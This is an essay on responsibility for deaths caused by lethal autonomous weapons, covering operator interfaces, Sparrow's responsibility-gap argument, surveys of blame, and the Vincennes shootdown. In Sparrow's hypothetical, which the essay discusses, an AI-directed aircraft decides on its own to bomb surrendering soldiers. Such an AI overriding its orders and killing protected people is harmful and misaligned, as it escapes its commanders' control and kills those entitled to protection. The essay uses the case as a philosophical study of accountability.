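# Human-machine interfaces and the responsibility gap in lethal autonomous weapons

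## Autonomous weapons, their interfaces and what responsibility requires

Lethal autonomous weapons select and attack targets without further human action once a person has activated them. Much of the debate about them is over who is responsible for the deaths they cause. That question is partly about equipment: what the people supervising a weapon see on their screens, what happens if they do nothing, and how long they have to act.

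In an air-defence system with an operator veto, the radar may detect an object that the software classifies as an incoming missile. A symbol then appears on the operator's screen with a countdown beside it, and the battery fires unless she presses a key before the countdown ends. She cannot see the sky, so she has to rely on the symbol, its label, some figures for speed and height, and whatever comes over the radio. Puscas (2022), in *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, reports that operators of the US Army's Patriot missile system had ten seconds for such a veto in 2003. If the object turns out to be an airliner or a friendly jet, someone will point out that the operator could have stopped the launch. Whether it is fair to blame her depends on the conditions under which she had to decide.

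### Weapons that attack and software that advises

In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) explains how an autonomous weapon system works. Sensors measure heat, movement, shape or radar signals. Software compares the readings with a "target profile", a generalised description such as the radar signature and speed of a type of military vehicle. A match triggers the strike. The person who activates the weapon therefore does not choose the particular object it will hit, and probably will not know which object that will be or exactly when and where the strike will happen.

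A weapon can be autonomous without artificial intelligence. The ICRC counts mines as crude autonomous weapons, along with the close-in systems that defend ships against missiles and some loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they detect a target. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), a policy directive, has a very similar definition but does not apply to mines. It also states that a weapon remains autonomous when an operator can override it, so the air-defence battery is still autonomous despite its veto key. According to the ICRC, human operators supervise almost all autonomous weapons in real time and can intervene, and armed forces typically use these weapons only against things like missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians. The ICRC also sees militaries loosening those limits, with more kinds of target, swarms, and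 AI in the targeting process.

A decision-support system is software that proposes targets or actions and formally leaves the decision to a human. Such software may filter and flag intelligence, forecast enemy movements, or nominate targets (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, Stockholm International Peace Research Institute). It can be used at every stage from compiling a target list to assessing the damage afterwards, whereas an autonomous weapon is used only once the attack is under way. An autonomous weapon that misidentifies a civilian as a combatant attacks the civilian, while the same error in a support system does no harm until a person believes the output and acts on it.

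That difference is less clear in practice than in principle. Blanchard and Bruun point to the Patriot missile system, which has a manual mode, in which the operator engages the target, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system does so by itself. Changing the setting moves the same equipment from one category to the other. Blanchard and Bruun also describe decision-support systems as de facto autonomous weapons when operators under time pressure approve whatever the software recommends.

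The same interface problems therefore arise whether the operator must approve an attack or can only veto it. In both cases, she knows the target only through a picture that software has already filtered, and she has limited time to question it. Approving out of habit is little different from failing to veto. The US directive also sets the same interface requirements for autonomous weapons and "semi-autonomous" ones, which it defines as weapons that engage only targets an operator has selected. The interface must be readily understandable to trained operators, give transparent feedback on the system's status, and provide clear procedures for activating and deactivating functions.

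### In, on and out of the loop

People who write about these weapons classify them by the human's role. A human is in the loop if she must approve each attack, on the loop if she supervises and can stop it, and out of the loop if she can do neither. The countdown in the air-defence cabin is an example of management by exception, in which the machine acts unless a human vetoes it in time. The phrase comes from business management, where it meant leaving routine matters to subordinates and attending only to exceptions. Unlike a manager, who could expect someone to report the exceptions, the missile operator has to find them herself among symbols that the software has already classified.

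The three labels describe a person's authority, but engineers who study operators have used the same words to describe how well the person understands what is going on. Kaber and Endsley, in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, class both monitoring an automated system and accepting or rejecting a computer's actions as out-of-the-loop performance. By that usage, an operator who approves every strike can already be out of the loop, since she is passively processing what the computer gives her. An assurance that there was "a human in the loop" therefore establishes who had the power to approve a strike, but not whether that person was in a position to judge it.

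### What an interface does

A human-machine interface is the hardware and software through which an operator receives information from a system and gives it commands. Puscas lists buttons, control panels, dashboards and touchscreens among its parts. In one example from Puscas, the operator enters a set of coordinates, and the system returns its own coordinates with an assessment of collateral damage. For control over a weapon, the interface's most important functions are letting the operator monitor the system and letting her override or stop it.

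Monitoring takes more than a legible screen. Puscas relies on the standard account of situation awareness, developed by the engineer Mica Endsley, which has three levels: perceiving the elements of a situation, comprehending what they mean, and projecting what will happen next. In the cabin, the operator first reads the height and speed of the object. She then has to realise that these figures fit an airliner on its usual route, and so foresee that it will fly past. A display may show her the figures clearly without helping her understand what they mean. She also needs to monitor the machine itself, above all which mode it is in and what it will do if she does not intervene.

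An operator needs enough time and a working connection to override an autonomous weapon. The US directive defines an operator-supervised autonomous weapon as one whose operator can intervene and end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". Blanchard and Bruun note that one military attraction of autonomous weapons is their ability to operate where communications are slow or an enemy blocks them. In such places the operator has little or no usable interface, so people must exercise any control over the weapon before they lose contact with it.

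### The two conditions of responsibility

Philosophers usually hold that a person is morally responsible only if she can affect the outcome (the control condition) and can know what she is doing (the knowledge condition). Both conditions go back to Aristotle, who excused people for what they did under compulsion or through ignorance. Neither control nor knowledge has to be complete. A driver is responsible for her driving although she cannot control the ice on the road or see round corners. Ignorance excuses people only if they are not to blame for it, so an operator who never looked at the screen is not excused by not knowing what was on it.

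An operator can lack control over an attack even when the veto key works. If the battery needs approval to fire, an operator who is unsure, busy with another alarm or has fainted prevents the attack by doing nothing. Under management by exception, the default is reversed, and the attack goes ahead unless she stops it. To stop it, she has to notice the symbol, doubt the label, find the command and press the key, and a lapse at any of these steps counts as consent. The time limit determines how many of the steps she can complete. If a second alarm takes up eight of her ten seconds, she has two seconds left to veto the attack. A poor display can remove control even from an unhurried operator. If it does not make clear that the battery is in automatic mode, she may wait for a request for approval that will never come.

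The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) observed that automation was creating jobs with very high levels of responsibility and very little to do. Puscas considers it unreasonable to expect an operator to stay constantly ready to intervene at the right moment, because humans cannot hold their attention that steadily. Soldiers have a duty to stay alert, and armies have always punished sentries who fall asleep, but this supports blaming an operator only if a person can actually perform the task for the length of a watch. If not, whoever designed the task is at least partly responsible for the lapse.

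An interface can deprive an operator of knowledge more easily than of control. If she has ten seconds to press a veto key, but the one check that would settle what the object is, a radio call to a neighbouring unit, takes thirty, she can press the key in time but has no good reason either to press it or to refrain. The veto therefore gives her no judgement to make. A display can have the same effect without time pressure, by showing a wrong label or placing the contradicting figure on another screen. Decision-support software is designed to reduce a cluttered picture to its relevant features, and Blanchard and Bruun note that this design choice may lead to harm without any human error or technical fault. Defaults can mislead less noticeably, because a target that arrives with "engage" already selected looks like one that somebody has checked.

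The person who activates an autonomous weapon cannot know exactly what it will strike, because it strikes whatever fits its target profile. The ICRC concludes that, at the moment of activation, commanders must assess the lawfulness of every strike the weapon might make, over the whole area and period in which it is active. It considers this possible only under strict limits on the types of target and the surroundings. The commander needs to know what sorts of object the weapon may encounter, while the operator needs to know what a particular object is and has less time to find out.

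An operator's responsibility is harder to judge when she shows automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without seeking or heeding contrary evidence, or algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is good. An operator with automation bias may have ignored correct information in front of her, which makes her harder to excuse than one whose screen was wrong. How much harder depends on whether her training and equipment encouraged the bias.

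### Feeling responsible, being blamed and deserving blame

The word "responsibility" has three senses, and one can apply to an operator when another does not. Felt responsibility is what the operator feels, attributed responsibility is what others assign to her, and deserved responsibility is what is justified. An operator whose screen was wrong may feel guilty for years, and a board of inquiry may blame her, although she met neither condition for deserved responsibility. Another operator may feel no responsibility because the battery fired "by itself", and may escape censure, although the evidence was in plain view and she had time to act on it.

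Psychologists can measure how responsible operators feel, and surveys and court records show whom others blame, but this evidence cannot show who deserves blame. That requires an argument from the two conditions and the facts of the case. Operators' feelings still matter, because a person who feels responsible for an outcome may check it more carefully.

The ICRC interprets international humanitarian law as requiring humans to determine whether the attacks they plan, decide upon or execute are lawful, and as holding them accountable for those determinations, which they cannot delegate to a machine. Blanchard and Bruun take the same view of both autonomous weapons and decision-support systems. Although this view rules out blaming the software, there may still be no person whom a court can properly convict. Blanchard and Bruun name two obstacles: software whose outputs nobody can explain, and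 the large number of people who shape a system between its design and its use. Legal and moral responsibility can also differ. A state may be legally responsible for a strike in which no individual was at fault, and an officer who broke no law may deserve moral blame for leaving a crew too little time to think.

When an operator lacks real control or adequate knowledge, there may be no one who can rightly be blamed for a death that seems to call for blame. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, and Robert Sparrow has argued that autonomous weapons create one. The opposite problem is that people may blame the operator anyway because she was the last person involved. Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system over which they had little control. Many who want to avoid both outcomes call for "meaningful human control", a disputed standard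 that requires humans to have enough control over the use of force to answer for it.

An operator's excuse does not by itself prove a responsibility gap. Other people set the ten-second limit on the veto and accepted a screen that did not show civilian air routes. They had months to consider the possible consequences, and they may meet both conditions for responsibility even though the operator met neither.

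## Sparrow's case that no one is responsible

The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" in a 2004 essay about machines that learn. Oimann (2023) explains in *The Responsibility Gap and LAWS* that when an ordinary machine causes an accident, most legal systems hold the developers responsible if it departed from its specification, and otherwise the user. Matthias argued that this division fails when a machine keeps changing after it leaves the factory. Suppose a recognition program adjusts itself to whatever its camera records. After six months it may classify farm vehicles as rocket launchers, although nobody wrote such a rule and the user cannot find it.

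Kneer and Christen (2023), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, present his reasoning as applying the control condition. A driver whose wheel comes off is blameless if she had the car checked regularly and could not have foreseen the failure. According to Matthias, the designers, owners and users of a learning machine can all be in the same position. Blaming the machine also makes little sense, which leaves a responsibility gap.

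The driver has this excuse only if the failure surprises her. If she knows that wheels on this model sometimes come off, she risks other people's lives whenever she drives. An armed force that buys a learning weapon knows that the weapon's behaviour may change. The force can also limit that change. The philosopher Seumas Miller (2025) points out in *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the weapon may be fairly predictable if it cannot learn during a mission. Testers can then at least examine the version that will be deployed. The weapon's unpredictability therefore depends partly on its owners' decisions, and they can be held responsible for those decisions.

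### The attack on the surrendering column

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applies the problem to war. He imagines an aircraft, directed by a sophisticated artificial intelligence, that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. The aircraft does this for a reason, not because of a targeting error or confused orders. Perhaps it calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden, or meant to frighten the soldiers looking on. A human pilot who did this would face a war-crimes charge, and Sparrow asks whom we should put on trial when there is no pilot.

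His argument runs as follows:

1. It is wrong to fight with a kind of weapon if, typically, no one can justly answer for the deaths it causes.
2. The programmers cannot justly answer for what a sufficiently autonomous weapon decides to do.
3. Neither can the commander who sent it.
4. Neither can the weapon.
5. It is therefore wrong to use such weapons.

Sparrow bases the opening claim on respect for the enemy. He writes that killing people without anyone taking responsibility for the decision treats them like vermin, and that the relatives of the dead are entitled to know who was responsible and why. He accepts that some accidents are no one's fault, but he rejects weapons whose nature makes such cases typical. He thinks anti-personnel mines are already weapons of this kind.

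Sparrow's argument is about weapons that do not exist, which would have something like beliefs, desires and values and would revise them from experience. He says that the "fire and forget" weapons of his own day raise no questions that other long-range weapons do not. His argument therefore does not apply directly to the air-defence battery with a veto key, which matches radar readings against a profile. It applies only to the extent that the people who built the battery and switched it on also cannot control its behaviour.

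### Programmers who could not predict it

Sparrow would blame the programmers if they had been negligent. Otherwise he excuses them for two reasons. First, if they warned the buyer that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong targets, whoever deploys it takes over the responsibility. Second, the more autonomous the weapon is, the more it can make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. He compares blaming them for such choices to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

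Comparing programmers to parents understates the programmers' responsibility. Programmers can choose a weapon's motives and test many copies of it in simulated surrenders before deploying it, whereas parents have no such control over a child. Negligence is failing to notice a risk that a careful person would have noticed, and recklessness is knowingly taking a risk without good enough reason. Neither requires anyone to predict the particular event. A programmer who builds a weapon that can weigh the burden of guarding prisoners can foresee that it may decide to kill some, even if she cannot know which ones.

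Oimann separates easy cases, in which someone uses the weapon as a tool for a crime, from hard ones, in which it does harm although no human acted intentionally or carelessly. Sparrow stipulates that the weapon made no mistake, which leaves open how careful its makers were. His example is a hard case only if they tested the weapon thoroughly, disclosed what they found, and had no sign that it would attack people who were surrendering. If all that is true, he is right to excuse them.

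### Commanders who knew the risk

Sparrow reports that armed forces prefer to hold the commander responsible, and he takes their reasoning seriously. An officer who orders an artillery barrage accepts that some shells may land off target, and he remains responsible for the people they kill. The same would hold for an officer who launched an autonomous weapon if the weapon were merely unpredictable. But Sparrow thinks autonomy is more than unpredictability, because the weapon chooses its own targets and the officer's orders influence the choice without determining it. Beyond some degree of autonomy, blaming the officer means blaming him for decisions he did not control. Sparrow admits that the sense in which the machine "could" have chosen otherwise "must remain somewhat mysterious".

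Miller replies that politicians and commanders who knew, or should have known, that a weapon would have unpredictable results are morally responsible when their decision to deploy it ends in unjust harm. The case of a dangerous dog supports him. If its owner lets it loose in a park, he does not determine whom it bites, but we blame him because he could foresee that kind of harm. The dog has desires of its own and learns from experience, yet nobody thinks it is morally responsible. Sparrow needs to explain why a weapon's choice should relieve the commander of responsibility when the dog's choice does not relieve its owner. When a soldier commits a murder that his general could not have foreseen, the soldier is to blame instead of the general. But in Sparrow's case, the weapon's choice relieves the commander even though the weapon cannot be responsible itself.

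Sparrow offers child soldiers as a precedent. Children make real decisions in battle, so their commanders do not fully control them, yet the children are too young to be held responsible for what they do. He concludes that when child armies kill civilians, no one is responsible for the deaths. Many people would instead blame the adult who armed the children all the more. Still, the comparison points to a wrong that the commander's recklessness does not cover. If an officer sends a child to assassinate one man and the child kills another, the officer is guilty of a terrible wrong in sending the child, but it is a different wrong from deciding to kill the second man.

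*Responsibility Gaps* describes a responsibility gap as a mismatch between how much responsibility the leading theories assign to people and how much our intuitions demand. On this description, a gap can be partial. A commander who recklessly launched Sparrow's aircraft would deserve serious blame, but perhaps less than a pilot who had looked at the surrendering men and bombed them.

Sometimes the commander will not have been reckless, because the risk was small and he had a pressing reason to take it. He may then be responsible without being blameworthy, a distinction Miller draws. He made the decision and can explain to the relatives why he thought the risk was worth taking. That seems to meet Sparrow's demand that someone accept responsibility for taking enemy lives, even if nobody deserves punishment. He cannot tell the relatives why the weapon attacked these particular men, but neither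 can an artillery officer whose shell went astray.

Champagne and Tonkens (2015), in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a person could accept responsibility in advance for what a machine will do, in exchange for a prestigious office. This guarantees that somebody will answer for the harm, but it gives the office-holder no more control over the weapon, which is why Sparrow fears that the officer will be punished unfairly. *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies* endorses a related worry, raised by the philosopher John Danaher, that strict command responsibility may punish people more than anyone thinks they deserve and is hard to apply in an organisation where many units share the work. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, is more optimistic and thinks that the existing chain of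 command can settle who is responsible. His approach works better than accepting responsibility in advance if each officer answers for a decision that he or she actually made.

### Why the machine cannot answer for it

Sparrow holds that nobody can be morally responsible unless others can punish or reward them, and that punishment has to make the offender suffer. Docking a robot's wages, locking it up or destroying it would punish it only if it suffered in a way that could move us to pity, and only if we would owe it something should it turn out to be innocent. A robot that met these conditions would be a moral person. Sending it to war would then no longer spare our soldiers, because the robot would count as one of them.

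Courts hold companies liable although a company feels no pain, which might seem to be a counterexample. Kneer and Christen mention a proposal by Christian List that AI systems could qualify as responsible agents in a similar way. Miller rejects the parallel because a company is made up of human beings whose actions constitute what it does, and a robot is not. A fine on a company also affects people who can change its conduct, while a fine on a weapon would affect only its owners. Sparrow's claim that the machine cannot be responsible therefore holds for any weapon now in prospect. Most of his critics accept it but think he excused the humans too quickly.

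### Many people responsible together

Miller says there is "arguably" no moral gap, and he holds more people responsible than just the commander. On his account, collective responsibility belongs to the individual members of a group. Each is responsible for their own contribution and, jointly with the others, for the outcome. People act jointly, in his sense, when each intentionally does a part, correctly believing that together they will achieve a shared end, which each has only because the others have it too.

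He illustrates this with a drone strike. A soldier reports a man digging by a road and suspects that he is laying a bomb. A drone crew studies close-up video, an analyst confirms the suspicion, the commander gives the order and the operator fires. The analyst never touches the weapon and the operator relies on the analyst's judgement, yet all of them share responsibility for the killing, and none can escape it by pointing out that he did only part of the work.

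Miller's account fits this strike better than it fits Sparrow's bombing. The drone crew meant to kill the man, whereas nobody meant the surrendering soldiers to die, so their deaths were not an end that the designers, officers and operators shared. These people are connected to the deaths because they knew, or should have known, of the danger and went ahead. Miller can include them because he also counts joint omissions, such as failing to prevent others from contributing. His denial of a gap in moral responsibility therefore depends on the harm being foreseeable. In Oimann's hard cases, where everyone took proper care, no one is to blame on his account.

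Miller does accept that there can be a legal or regulatory gap. Legal responsibility depends on the duties an institution attaches to its posts, and an army may not have given anyone the duty of checking how a weapon treats people who surrender. Miller thinks this can be repaired by creating the duty, so that whoever holds the post has a legal and often a moral responsibility that did not exist before. He would also allow courts to hold a whole unit criminally liable, with heavier penalties for commanders than for subordinates. Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, goes further and argues that AI produces an abundance of responsibility where others see a gap.

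### Human mistakes that already go unpunished

The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller defended autonomous weapons in a 2023 article on the concept of "the human" in the criticism of them. In reply to Sparrow's kind of argument, he accepts that there is a responsibility gap but denies that it is unique to these weapons. A soldier who fires a missile that has always been reliable, but which malfunctions and kills civilians, is not a criminal if he had no reason to suspect a fault. A soldier who attacks a civilian vehicle because he honestly believes it is an enemy tank commits no war crime either. Heller concludes that a gap created by autonomous weapons matters only if it is larger than the one armies already have with human soldiers. He expects it to be smaller because he thinks machines will misidentify fewer targets.

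Marta Bo answered Sparrow in her 2025 paper *Countering the "Humans vs. AWS" Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*. She agrees that war crimes law rarely covers mistakes, but she does not think we have to accept this. She cites Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan, who found that the many layers of targeting let everyone involved in a fatal strike feel blameless. The targeting staff believe the commander pushed them into an unrealistic casualty estimate, while the commander believes he relied on good intelligence. Calling the result a "mistake" can conceal a faulty procedure that somebody could have corrected.

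Bo also doubts that Heller's comparison can be made. There are no good statistics on human errors in targeting, so the comparison has no baseline. An accuracy rate measured on one set of data may not hold in the next battle. Above all, armies mostly use people and AI together, and the errors of one lead to errors by the other. Suppose an analyst labels the training images badly, the software then misclassifies a van, and an operator in a hurry approves the strike. It would be arbitrary to count the death as either "human error" or "machine error".

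Her objections show that a responsibility gap is not acceptable just because it already exists. They do not show that autonomous weapons would widen the gap, and if the comparison is as hard to make as she says, her side cannot draw a conclusion from it either. Even if the machines proved more accurate, Heller's argument would not satisfy Sparrow, who objects to a weapon that typically leaves no one to answer for its victims, however few they are. An army could reasonably prefer a weapon that kills ten civilians for whom no one answers to one that kills a hundred for whom someone does. To reject that preference, Sparrow has to hold either that being able to blame someone is worth the extra deaths, or that more civilians will die in the long run if commanders expect no consequences. He mentions the likely effect on prosecutions but gives no evidence on how many civilians would die.

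Bo expects criminal law to change. The war crime of attacking civilians requires direct intent, which a commander who only took a risk does not have. She thinks courts will turn to what people knew, what risks they could foresee, and what they failed to do, such as supervise a weapon. When she wrote her reply, no court had tried anyone for a war crime committed with an AI-enabled targeting system.

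### What the operator could see

Sparrow's candidates for responsibility do not include an operator who watches the weapon and can stop it. He expects such operators to disappear because combat is becoming too fast for human decisions, enemies will attack the radio link, and once one state gives up human oversight, others will have strong reasons to follow. Until then, he thinks requiring an operator's approval will avoid the responsibility gap. But the requirement may not be enough, since an operator may have no way of judging what she approves.

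Sparrow comes close to recognizing that interface design affects a pilot's responsibility. He describes software for fighter pilots that turns radar data into moving icons, which indicate what each object probably is, how great a threat it poses and where it is going. He asks whether we can still hold the pilot responsible for shooting if the icons are wrong, but leaves the question open and asks who is responsible for the decisions behind the icons. He does not ask what else the pilot could see, or how long he had to look. He takes the pilot's knowledge and control as given, although the people who designed the cockpit partly determined them.

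An operator with an abort key could supervise the aircraft in Sparrow's example through either of two consoles. One shows her two minutes of live video, in which men are walking with their hands up. The other shows a symbol labelled "hostile infantry" and gives her ten seconds to act. The aircraft is equally autonomous and unpredictable in both cases. If she watches the video and does nothing, she is responsible for the deaths, because she can know what is about to happen and can prevent it. She has a good excuse if all she sees is the symbol. Whether anyone is to blame therefore depends on more than the weapon's autonomy.

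Miller builds this into his conditions for weapons that an operator can override. In the best case, the operator and her superiors have enough time and information to judge every target reasonably reliably. In a mass attack they cannot judge each target, but they can still decide whether to start or stop the whole defence, and they are responsible for that decision. Against a single fast attacker near civilians, the operator may be physically able to press the key but have no time to judge reliably. Miller then holds responsible the commanders who decided to use the weapon under those conditions. He would prohibit weapons that no one can override.

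Sparrow excuses the programmers because they could not predict the weapon's choices. This excuse does not cover the people who designed or accepted the console, because a misleading label can leave the operator ignorant without any choice by the weapon. Sparrow could answer that some future weapons will be too fast or too far away for any console to help. In that case, the question becomes who fielded a weapon that nobody could supervise, and what information they had about it from the test reports.

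### Whom onlookers blame

Sparrow also claims that people "typically baulk" at the idea that a machine could be morally responsible. Kneer and Christen tested this claim with his own example in a study published in 2024. According to their 2023 draft, they recruited 398 people in the United States, Japan and Germany and analysed the answers of 307, after excluding those who failed an attention check, answered too fast or were not native speakers. Participants read that a General Smith had sent an aircraft to attack a metal factory, but its pilot bombed a column of surrendering soldiers instead. Some were told that the pilot was Woods, an experienced human, and others that it was EMEX2, an autonomous AI system. They then rated how morally responsible the pilot and the general were, from 1 to 7.

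The table gives the differences between the two versions as Cohen's d, which measures the distance between two averages in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

| Moral responsibility | All | US | Japan | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot: higher if human | 0.89 | 0.62 | 0.80 | 1.22 |
| General: higher if he sent the AI | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
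| Average of pilot and general: no significant difference | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.22 | 0.33 |

Participants found the bombing about equally wrong in both versions. They held the human pilot more responsible than the AI, but they also blamed the AI, whose average rating was above the midpoint of the scale in the United States and Germany and close to it in Japan. They blamed the general more when he had sent the machine. The draft's claim that people partly exculpate humans who work with autonomous systems is therefore misleading about the general, although the general who sent the AI received less blame than the human pilot in the other version. Participants assigned the machine part of the responsibility that would have gone to a human pilot.

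The average for the pilot and general was about the same in both versions, which fits Danaher's idea of a "retribution gap", in which people want to blame someone for a harm even though no one deserves blame. The sample was large enough to detect a medium difference in that average but could easily have missed a small one. The example has no operator, console or veto, so it cannot show how any of these would affect blame.

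*The political viability of AI on the battlefield* (Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer, 2025) reports three survey experiments that do include an operator. The experiments used a representative sample of the American public and varied how much of the work the human and the machine did. When a mistake killed civilians, respondents blamed the drone operator less the more autonomous the machine was. Their trust in the system's reliability hardly changed between full human and full machine autonomy, so they were probably not excusing the operator for relying on a machine they thought especially dependable.

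This offers limited reassurance to anyone who fears that operators will become moral crumple zones. Bo cites aviation cases with the opposite result, in which the pilot continued to take the blame after automated systems had taken over much of the flying. Survey respondents also learn at the outset how autonomous the machine was, while after a real accident this is often in dispute, and the manufacturer and the armed force have an interest in the answer. Armies also assign blame by their own procedures, as in the reprimand after a Patriot shootdown in 2003.

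Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame?*, studied people and machines that act independently of each other. In three studies with 628 participants, they described harms in driving, medicine and military decision-making and varied which agent had broken a norm. Participants blamed the agent that broke the norm more than the one that kept to it, and this effect did not depend on whether the agent was human. In the third study, the more participants blamed one agent, the less they blamed the other. Kneer and Christen had found a large difference in how people judged human and machine pilots who did the same thing. The results may differ partly because Kneer and Christen's machine acted under a general who had sent it, whereas Meier and colleagues' agents acted on their own.

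None of these results shows who deserves blame. People blamed EMEX2, but if Sparrow and Miller are right, a machine cannot deserve blame. The trade-off that Meier and colleagues found doesn't show who deserves it either, because responsibility is not a fixed amount to be divided among people. If two officers each approve a weapon they know to be defective, neither is less guilty because the other also approved it. Judging an operator fairly would also require facts that a short description omits, such as what her screen showed and whether she had time to check it.

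Some philosophers tie responsibility closely to resentment, indignation and the other attitudes with which people respond to wrongdoing. In *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, Oimann and Tollon count the weight of these attitudes among the main unsettled questions behind the debate. But even if being responsible means being a proper object of resentment, showing that the resentment is proper requires an argument, since a survey shows only that it is common.

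The findings matter more for what is likely to happen after an unlawful strike. Kneer and Christen warn that people with something to hide could exploit the public's readiness to blame machines. A commander who fielded a badly tested weapon has a reason to stress how autonomous it was. But Kneer and Christen's participants blamed the general more for sending an AI, so the tactic may fail for a commander. Zwald and colleagues' results suggest that it would help the operator.

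## Two mistaken shootdowns: USS Vincennes in 1988 and Patriot in 2003

Military investigators have had to judge real cases, unlike the respondents in those surveys, who judged invented ones in which the researchers supplied all the facts. In July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, and in March and April 2003 US Army Patriot batteries destroyed a British jet and an American one during the invasion of Iraq. Each time, someone with the authority to stop the attack had a false picture of what was in the sky. Investigators later worked out much of what the crews' equipment had displayed, so these cases can be used to examine how far the interface excuses the people who relied on it.

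### What the screens on Vincennes showed

On the morning of 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes was firing on Iranian gunboats in the southern Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that airliners shared with the Iranian air force. The Airbus, bound for Dubai with some 290 people on board, was 27 minutes late. About seven minutes after take-off, two missiles from Vincennes destroyed it. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the investigation, and General George Crist of US Central Command and Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, reviewed his findings. Their reviews open the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988).

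Vincennes carried Aegis, a combat system that combines radar, computers and displays and can follow many aircraft and ships at once. The senior officers sat in front of four large screens. Each aircraft appeared on them as a symbol with a line showing its course and speed, and an operator could attach a short label to it. The large screens could not show altitude in real time. To find it, an officer had to select the aircraft at his own console and read a separate text display, which also gave the track number, course, speed, bearing and range.

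That figure was the altitude at a single moment. In *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, the engineer Mary Cummings (2006) points out that the display did not show how fast the altitude was changing. In the middle of a battle, controllers had to compare readings taken at different times and calculate the change in their heads, on paper or with a calculator. A reading of 9,000 feet could come from a climbing airliner or a descending fighter. The airliner was approaching the ship as it climbed, not moving away as Cummings writes. This made the mistake easier, since an attacker would also have been approaching.

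The ship's data tapes let the investigators compare the flight with what the crew believed about it.

| Time (GMT) | Distance (nautical miles) | Recorded altitude (feet) | On board Vincennes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 | 900 | Radar detects the aircraft; an operator labels it "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 06:50 | 34 | 6,160 | An operator announces a possible F-14 fighter |
| 06:51 | 28 | about 7,000 | An officer tells headquarters that the ship will fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turns away |
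| 06:52 | 20 | 10,000 | The captain holds his fire |
| 06:53–06:54 | 15 to 10 | above 10,000 and rising | An operator reports that the aircraft is descending |
| 06:54:05 | about 9 | above 13,000 | The captain turns the firing key |
| 06:54:43 | 8 | 13,500 | The missiles hit |

### How Flight 655 became an F-14

The airliner was first labeled "unknown, assumed enemy" because standing staff instructions required American ships in the Gulf to treat every aircraft coming out of Iran that way until something showed otherwise.

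The second came from an indicator that its operator had left set to the wrong distance. Warships query aircraft through identification friend or foe (IFF), in which a radio signal prompts an automatic coded reply. Flight 655 replied throughout in Mode III, which both airliners and military aircraft can use. However, the identification supervisor on Vincennes saw a Mode II reply on a separate indicator, with a code that intelligence reports had linked to Iranian F-14s. The airliner had no Mode II equipment. The supervisor had set his indicator to accept replies from the distance of Bandar Abbas, and he had to adjust this setting by hand to follow the aircraft as it flew on. The investigators thought he had probably picked up a military aircraft on the ground at the airfield, because atmospheric conditions that day carried signals unusually far.

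The central Aegis computer never attached a Mode II code to Flight 655. But the supervisor announced an F-14 over the ship's internal circuit, and another operator typed the label onto the large screen. Officers who looked up then saw "F-14" beside the symbol, with no indication that the label was based on one momentary reading from another device. One officer suggested that the aircraft might be an airliner. The supervisor had checked the airline timetable when the aircraft first appeared, but Flight 655 had been scheduled to leave almost half an hour earlier.

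Crowe argued that the false label made little difference, because without it the aircraft would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile" and the captain would have had to treat it the same way. If he was right, the default in the staff instructions did more harm than the misread indicator. The people who wrote those instructions had more time to think about airliners than a captain has when an aircraft is closing on his ship. Crist accepted that the guidance needed correcting and said he would have it changed.

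### Why the crew thought it was descending

In the last half-minute before the captain fired, the tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who passed on information about air contacts, repeatedly reported that the aircraft was descending. By Crist's account, he said it was dropping 1,000 feet per mile, and he was shouting towards the end. His own console's text display would have shown it climbing. Other operators had been reading the altitude correctly, and the ship's radio challenges gave it as 4,000 feet at 06:49 and 7,000 feet at 06:51.

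Fogarty called in a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist to explain why the men's memories differed from the tapes. They pointed to fatigue, stress and what they called "scenario fulfillment", in which someone who is sure of what is happening rejects or misreads whatever does not fit. The coordinator was sure that an F-14 was ignoring warnings and coming straight for his ship. Intelligence reports had warned of an attack over the Fourth of July weekend, and F-14s had recently moved to Bandar Abbas. The men in the room were also coping with a jammed gun and a turn so sharp that books and loose equipment fell off the desks.

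The coordinator's report went to the officer who advised the captain on air threats. This officer had the correct altitude on his console but did not look at it. He testified that he had worked with the men who were reporting and "had no reason to doubt them". Captain Will Rogers, whose display was set to the gunboats, relied on this adviser. Rogers did not normally use the text display because he thought his operators were better at reading it.

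Display design therefore helps to explain why nobody corrected the report that the aircraft was descending, but not why a man with a rising altitude figure in front of him made that report. The psychological explanation is more convincing for that part of the error. An upward arrow beside the aircraft's symbol on the large screen would have shown the captain, his adviser and everyone else facing it that the report was wrong. Without one, each of them had to think of checking, select the right aircraft and compare two readings. Crowe recommended showing "ascending" or "descending" on the large screens, and thought the captain needed some way to separate crucial information from the rest. He also insisted that Aegis had "performed as designed", which is consistent with his recommendations because a system can meet its specification and still be hard to use in combat.

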